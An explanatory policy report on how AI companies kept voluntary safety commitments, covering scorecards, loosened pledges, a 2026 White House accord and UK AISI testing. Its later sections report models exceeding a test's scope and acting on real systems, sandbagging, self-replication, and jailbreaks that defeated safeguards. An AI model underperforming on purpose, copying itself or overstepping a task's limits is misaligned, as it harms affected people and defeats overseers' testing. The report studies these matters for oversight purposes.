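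### How Wang and colleagues scored the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most comprehensive study of the White House commitments. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to all 16 signatories, producing 480 scores. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 363 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

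Wang and colleagues scored companies using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. A company scored zero on an indicator if it had broken the promise or had kept it without publishing adequate evidence.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
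| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |
| **Average** | **52%** |

Scores differed widely from one commitment to another. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger listed in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% on securing model weights, where 11 of them scored zero.

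This pattern fits the earlier prediction that voluntary standards work better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. It could also arise if companies kept all their promises but publicised their products more than their security.

Companies scored highest, at 92%, on identifying AI-generated audio and images. Half of them made no models that produced either, and received full marks by default. Palantir, for instance, met 11 of the 30 indicators, four of them by default. It met seven of the other 26, or 27%.

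### Scoring one promise: access to model weights

One of the three indicators on weight security covers who inside a company can access the weights. The companies had promised to limit access "to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues awarded the point only if there was published evidence that a company restricted access to the weights specifically, not just to its code or training data.

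OpenAI got the point because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can use sensitive resources, including model weights. Amazon did not get the point because the researchers found no published evidence that it limited access to the staff who needed it. Each indicator is worth a thirtieth of the total, so this lowered Amazon's score by 3.3 percentage points.

Amazon may well have restricted access just as tightly. A large cloud computing company has strong commercial reasons to do so, and Amazon did get the point for describing how it secures weights in general. The point OpenAI received does not establish that AccessManager would stop a determined employee. Some secrecy is also sensible, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone steal the weights.

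The scores of zero also need careful interpretation. Meta scored zero on weight security, but its flagship model at the time, Llama 3.3, had open weights. The commitment covered proprietary and unreleased weights, so Meta's lack of disclosure matters only for models whose weights it had not released. The average of 17% is good evidence that companies disclosed little about security, but much weaker evidence that their security was poor.

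### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Scoring the main Seoul promise looks easier, since a company either published a framework by February 2025 or didn't. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve were among the 20 signatories, so at most twelve signatories met the deadline. The other eight included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Z.ai still had not published a framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

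A typical framework covers a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists other features the frameworks share, including a timetable for tests, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. It also finds that Nvidia and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular fields of use, while other companies concentrate on catastrophes.

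Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% on SaferAI's scale means a framework omits the practice and 100% means the company carries it out in an exemplary way. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

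The table below compares the median with what a company would score if it copied the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 28% |
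| **Overall** | **18%** | **51%** |

The absolute scores are low partly because the companies are measured against industries such as airlines and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The gap between the two columns is harder to excuse, because companies could nearly triple the median score by copying one another's practices. The gap is widest in governance, where improvement requires no scientific breakthrough. Anthropic was the only company to document anything like a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

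Analysis matters most for the Seoul promise, because the signatories had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. A company could therefore publish a framework as promised but do little to meet the promise about what it should contain.

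### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on a wider range of conduct. Its July 2026 scorecard assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside tests and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

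Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed the Seoul commitments |
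|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Yes |

No company scored above a D+ for existential safety. Mistral ranked last even though it is based in the European Union, which has a strict AI law. This is weak evidence against the idea that strict laws make companies more careful, because Mistral is only one company and the index doesn't isolate the law's effect on it.

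The index has an advantage over the other two studies because some of its evidence comes from testing models directly, and a company can't improve those test results just by publishing a policy. Its grades for current harms draw on four sets of published benchmarks, which measure things like whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

Its disadvantage is that the grades depend heavily on judgement, including the institute's choice of indicators. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could do neither and still test its models carefully.

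Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D to an F in the 2026 edition after it did not return the survey, the first time it had failed to do so since the index began. xAI may have become less careful, less open or both, but the institute had also added two indicators and a new panel member.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three companies in both the index and the study of the White House promises. Anthropic also leads SaferAI's rating. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the ratings aren't fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's evidence.

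### Publication, practice and vague promises

All three scorecards depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A developer can therefore gain marks by describing its existing security well, without becoming any safer, and a careful but secretive developer can lose marks.

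A developer may disclose which tests it ran without revealing how rushed they were. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower said that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, a story like this could not have lowered OpenAI's score, even if it was accurate.

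Almost any action can count as keeping a vague promise. The companies promised the White House that they would protect children, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though, as they noted, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They deliberately gave credit for helpful steps and deducted nothing for conduct that undermined a commitment. This is a defensible way to score such loose wording, but it makes the scores generous.

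Reviewers can disagree even about a promise that sounds concrete. The companies had promised to reward people who reported weaknesses in their systems. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks, saying its reward scheme covered problems with its models. But Transformer, citing Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, had reported in July 2024 that the scheme excluded these problems. Stein-Perlman said the promise was worded so loosely that a scheme could exclude many model problems and still arguably comply.

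Another problem with counting documents is that a company can weaken its framework and still be counted as having one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the 2026 index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. These changes didn't reduce the number of published frameworks.

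### Signatories, non-signatories and the missing baseline

Ideally, researchers would test whether promises changed anything by comparing companies that signed with similar companies that didn't, as King and Lenox did for chemical manufacturers. The study of the White House commitments can't provide this comparison because all 16 companies had signed.

Wang and colleagues compare early signatories with later ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September averaged under 45%. The extra two months are unlikely to explain much of the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged about 74%, against roughly 40% for the rest. The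 members were also the largest or most advanced developers, with the most staff to write safety documents.

The AI Safety Index allows a crude comparison between seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments and two that didn't, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The signatories average 1.45 and the non-signatories 0.67. But Alibaba scores higher than two signatories, xAI and Mistral, and almost the same as a third, Z.ai. On safety frameworks, the subject of the main Seoul promise, Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F.

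Signing therefore made no visible difference for companies that didn't follow through. The comparison also favours signatories, because the index counts the Seoul commitments as an indicator. Both non-signatories are Chinese companies that face different laws and customs about disclosure, so the gap in averages can't be attributed to the commitments.

A comparison over time would help more, but none of the three scorecards applies the same measures to the years before and after signing. Wang and colleagues accepted evidence from the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it did before promising them. OpenAI launched its reward scheme for reporting flaws in April 2023, three months before the White House commitments. For the Paris summit, OpenAI pointed out that it had published system cards, its reports on model safety, for five models since the Seoul summit, but it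 had already published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before it signed any commitments.

The best evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect is the timing of the safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit, so the commitments had little to do with those three. The other nine appeared afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first half of February 2025, around the deadline, so the commitments very probably changed what some developers published, or at least when they published it. The scorecards contain no comparable evidence that the commitments delayed or stopped a release.

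### Common expectations and later laws

It may be unfair to judge the White House commitments only by how well companies kept them, because they were meant to be temporary, and the companies said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. When the commitments were announced, Ee and O'Brien wondered whether they would become a basis for regulation or a way to block it.

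So far, voluntary commitments look like a step towards binding rules. Negotiators at Seoul reused the White House list, and legislators then wrote the safety framework from the Seoul commitments into law. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework meeting set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for violating it. Legislators might have invented something similar without the voluntary version, but they would have had no working examples to copy. Developers that had already published a framework would also have struggled to argue that writing one was impossible.

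Shared promises also give outsiders a standard for judging companies. Before 2023, a critic who thought a developer was careless first had to argue about what careful conduct would look like. Anthropic now keeps a public page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it has done, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. When one company publishes a demanding measure, its competitors have more trouble dismissing it as impractical.

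This is a mixed result for a government without a binding statute. Britain helped to secure the Seoul commitments, but they may have had more influence through EU and Californian laws than through anything the UK government has done domestically. Some of the weakness of the voluntary frameworks has also carried over into those laws. If a company says only that it "may consider" a pause, a regulator will struggle to prove that it broke its own framework by not pausing.

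## What happened to commitments that became costly to keep

The scorecards mostly measured promises that were easy for companies to keep. A harder test is whether a company keeps a voluntary commitment when doing so means losing time or customers to a rival. Four decisions from 2025 and 2026 come close to that test. In three, a developer loosened a commitment or was late in meeting one. In the fourth, a developer held back although no law required it.

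These four cases are not a random sample. Journalists notice when a prominent company drops a promise, and companies publicise their own restraint, but a team that quietly delays a launch to finish its tests, or quietly skips them, usually leaves no public trace. Nobody knows how many commitments have become similarly hard to keep, so the cases can't show how often companies abandon them. Two of the four involve Anthropic, partly because it had promised more than most of its rivals and so had more promises it could break.

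### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

The least demanding of these promises was to publish a document. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would report on the abilities and limits of significant new models. At Seoul it also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the customary report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a six-page card 22 days later, on 16 April, and a fuller version on 28 April.

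Google said the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card before general availability in June, but members of the public had been using the model since March. The promise covered public releases, and Google had in effect decided for itself which releases counted.

In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It also told *TIME* that it had shared the model in question with the UK's AI Security Institute only after releasing it. Parliament could have made publication compulsory but had not, so a letter was the signatories' main tool.

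Google said it had already tested the model, so keeping the promise would have meant writing up the results faster or launching about three weeks later. Either would have been a small sacrifice compared with abandoning a model, but Google still launched before publishing. Publishing test results is a small burden only when it doesn't delay a launch. That November, Google did publish a model card on the day it released Gemini 3 Pro. The protest may have helped, but the European Union's duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August, are at least as good an explanation.

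### OpenAI's allowance for a careless rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "high" capability in an area such as biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

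Without the exception, OpenAI might have to withhold or restrict a product while a competitor sold something similar. OpenAI bases the exception on marginal risk, meaning how much danger a release adds to what already exists. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to the least protected model, so strict safeguards at another developer may achieve little once a poorly protected model is available.

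The reasoning behind the exception is sound for some kinds of misuse but much weaker for loss of control. A rival's carelessness does not make it less harmful for OpenAI's own model to evade oversight. And if every developer adopted such an exception, a single reckless release would permit all of them to lower their safeguards.

Lowering safeguards to match the market would once have breached OpenAI's framework, and it can now count as compliance. The change doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards, but it reduces the damage to the company's reputation if it does. Concern for reputation is the main pressure on companies to keep voluntary commitments, and the requirement to acknowledge any adjustment publicly preserves some of it.

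### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than either company. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". There was no limit on how far Anthropic could fall behind its rivals, because a pause would last until the safeguards were ready.

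Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's main argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

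Free-riding among rivals makes this argument plausible. Anthropic said it had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, so the original promise was partly a bet that others would follow. To some extent they did, although most rivals' frameworks were vague about when a company would stop. But the argument has no natural limit, because a developer can nearly always point to a less careful competitor and could use the same reasoning to drop almost any expensive safeguard.

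Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced its commitment to pause with a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic therefore exchanged a promise about its training decisions for promises about what it publishes and who checks it. It has published some of this material, including a redacted risk report dated August 2026. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May, making four in about three months.

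Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic regard its change to the policy as a broken commitment, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic had always said it would update the policy, and it announced this change openly. Still, a promise that a company can rewrite lasts only as long as rewriting it looks more damaging than keeping it. Anthropic had announced no pause under the policy before dropping the commitment, so nobody can tell whether it would have paused when the policy required it.

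### Anthropic's delayed training run

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without the commitment in place. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of its next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

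Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models at an increasing speed. In the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a "first small step".

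The training delay is a rare case of restraint at the deepest level of effect. Two groups have estimated how much time such measures gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives figures from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

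| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

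By Lifland's median estimate, a 42-day delay postpones danger by about a twentieth of that time. The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period has more effect because it recurs with every new model, but Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait also assume that it stays in place throughout the period of rapid automation, which is a strong assumption because the wait is an experiment.

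Both sets of estimates come from the same model of events that haven't happened, so their agreement adds little confidence. Lifland suspects the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low, and it measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay harmed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors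 did not expect the delay to do serious damage.

Anthropic's two decisions show that a company's conduct can differ from its written commitments. The company had announced no pause when it dropped its promise to pause, and it later delayed a training run even though it had not promised to. A reviewer who read only its safety framework would have missed the delay, and a government could not have counted on it.

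### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest voluntary commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later announcements name xAI's owner, SpaceX, in its place. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the White House commitments of 2023, are not on the list.

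The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) calls it voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its status is uncertain, as reflected in the CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu (2026) more bluntly summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

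The accord initially had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
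| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent directors meet to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's dates are an improvement on the promises of 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will struggle to dispute what the commitment meant. The accord also moves faster than legislation has, since the audit duty in Illinois doesn't start until January 2028.

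The companies have promised to hire auditors by a set date, but have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A developer could keep its promise by signing a contract, then release several models before any auditor reports on them. The commitments also do not require a company to delay a release if an auditor objects. Like the red-teaming promises of 2023, they cover how models are checked but do not specify what a company must do if the checks find problems.

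By 6 December none of the accord's deadlines had arrived, so it had produced only a timetable. The most progress came on a separate promise. In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he reported that the company had begun working with them. If the evaluators can see training schedules, they could also check whether the November delay was real.

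In October the administration's task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A credible threat to do so could make the companies keep promises they would otherwise neglect.

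### Developers' case for binding rules

Some of the strongest support for legislation now comes from people inside the companies. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress across the industry. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

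In his November essay, Amodei turned this into an outline for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a government agency extended the period, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

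The November delay shows that a company can slow down alone, at least when it is near the front and the delay is brief, so the claim that none can is too strong if taken literally. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one his company, Anthropic, has adopted by itself, which gives a rough idea of the limit on acting alone. That fits the earlier model of compliance, in which a rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of delay.

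A national law would solve only part of the problem. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. American companies bound by the same law could stop worrying about each other but would still have a Chinese rival to fear. The argument for binding competitors therefore applies to foreign companies too, though a national law covering the current leaders would still reach the companies closest to building the most dangerous models.

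Critics reply that developers want regulation to protect their own position. Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects a familiar version of the charge, that Amodei stokes public fear to slow competitors. Amodei's motives are hard to establish and matter less than what the rules would do.

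Some rules would favour incumbents. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. A licensing system could also let established companies shape the tests that newcomers must pass. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as New York does with its requirement to publish a safety framework, but a small company may still build a dangerous model.

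The charge is less convincing against a waiting period, which would mainly affect companies whose new models are well ahead of existing ones, so a challenger trying to catch up might never trigger it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with it. A company seeking protection would not obviously choose either position, though a rich developer can survive lawsuits that would ruin a small one.

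## Government safety institutes that test models by agreement

Government testers, like the evaluators embedded at Anthropic, depend on invitations from developers. Since 2023 several countries have set up safety institutes whose staff know how to examine a frontier model but have no legal right to see one before its release. The best documented, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has found flaws that developers then fixed. In autumn 2026 it briefly lost its early access to American models.

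### How AISI obtains and tests models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. DSIT (2026) counted over 100 technical staff in its annual report. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years' funding at the earlier rate.

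These are large sums for a public body of this kind. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) noted that the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million for existing regulators. But the companies have far more money. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, like the one in the earlier example, takes in more than £66 million a day.

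Several of AISI's senior staff used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. People with that background know where to look for problems, but they may also find it harder to criticise former colleagues.

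DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers. The detailed terms are mostly private, but OpenAI described some of its cooperation in September 2025. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, the company gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Ordinary customers don't have this access and would need much longer to find the same flaws.

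AISI often tests a model with its safeguards switched off to measure what it can do. In a cyber test, for example, it may ask the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers repeat the task many times because a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. They leave the safeguards on and have experts try to get past them when they want to measure how well a developer can prevent misuse. A high score in a test without safeguards therefore doesn't mean a member of the public could get the same results from the released product.

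AISI also studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether they could evade human control, and how they might manipulate people. It tests some models before release and some afterwards.

AISI then shares its findings with the developer and government officials. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this as "day-to-day engagement" that helps companies make risk-aware decisions about deployment. The company can still release a model that worries AISI. It also chooses which models to submit, how early to submit them and how much to reveal about them.

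### What developers have changed

DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by March 2026. AISI's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The AI minister told Parliament that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with "a large number" of these before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI had found "dozens" of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

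Neither description is enough to calculate what share of the flaws developers fixed. That share matters because a company could fix ten flaws and release the model with the two worst still unfixed. The figure of 30 models also doesn't separate tests before release from tests afterwards, when a finding can no longer affect the launch.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It said some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in the filters that detect dangerous requests. The same month, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that AISI had developed, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one technique.

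The companies changed their practices, which goes further than most of the promises and documents that the scorecards measured. Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative. But OpenAI and Anthropic were admitting that outsiders had beaten their defences, which a company would not usually invent.

AISI's influence on release decisions is much less clear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged in the model's system card that one of AISI's jailbreaks had evaded every layer of protection and that the company was still patching it. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would set off enough warnings to get their account banned.

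The launch may have been reasonable, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested and a developer that waited for a flawless model would never release one. But OpenAI made that judgement about its own product, and AISI could only advise. These accounts include no case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI's findings, though this is weak evidence that it never happened, since quiet delays seldom become public.

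Safeguards have improved. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain malicious requests, though it also found that the strength of safeguards varied between models. AISI deserves only part of the credit, because developers also employ their own testers, hire others and have commercial reasons to prevent a scandal. Its most plausible contributions are access to the government's knowledge of weapons and cyber threats, and testers whose employer gains nothing from an early launch.

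The clearest recent finding came on 1 December 2026, when AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well protected and contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

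AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Independent confirmation is useful to a government that would otherwise have to take the company's word. However, both models were already in use when AISI published the results, and AISI has not yet publicly faced the harder case of considering a model more dangerous than its developer does.

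### What can go wrong in a test

A test can understate a model's danger if the testers stop too soon. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget evaluations may miss what a model could do with more computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168, so a tester who stopped every attempt at $100 would have missed at least half of the successes.

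Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI tests for this and for other abilities a model would need to escape human control. In its self-replication tests, in which a model tries to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. If a model becomes able to recognise a test and hide its abilities, a reassuring result from AISI will be weaker evidence of safety than it is now.

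Testing can itself cause problems. In late July 2026, AISI ran cyber tests with internet access, which was then its usual practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, which also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm.

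The AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident report on 4 August and later tightened the security of its test environments. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute accepted that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. A regulator with full legal powers could make the same mistake, so the incident is a reason to fund secure testing and has little bearing on whether testing should be voluntary.

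AISI showed some independence by publicly naming Anthropic's model as the one behind the most serious episode, even though a tester that relies on developers' goodwill has a reason to keep quiet about their failures. Anthropic responded by investigating the model's behaviour and published its analysis on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. It withheld its next Mythos model from AISI in the meantime, but press reports connect that decision with a White House request.

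### The interruption of autumn 2026

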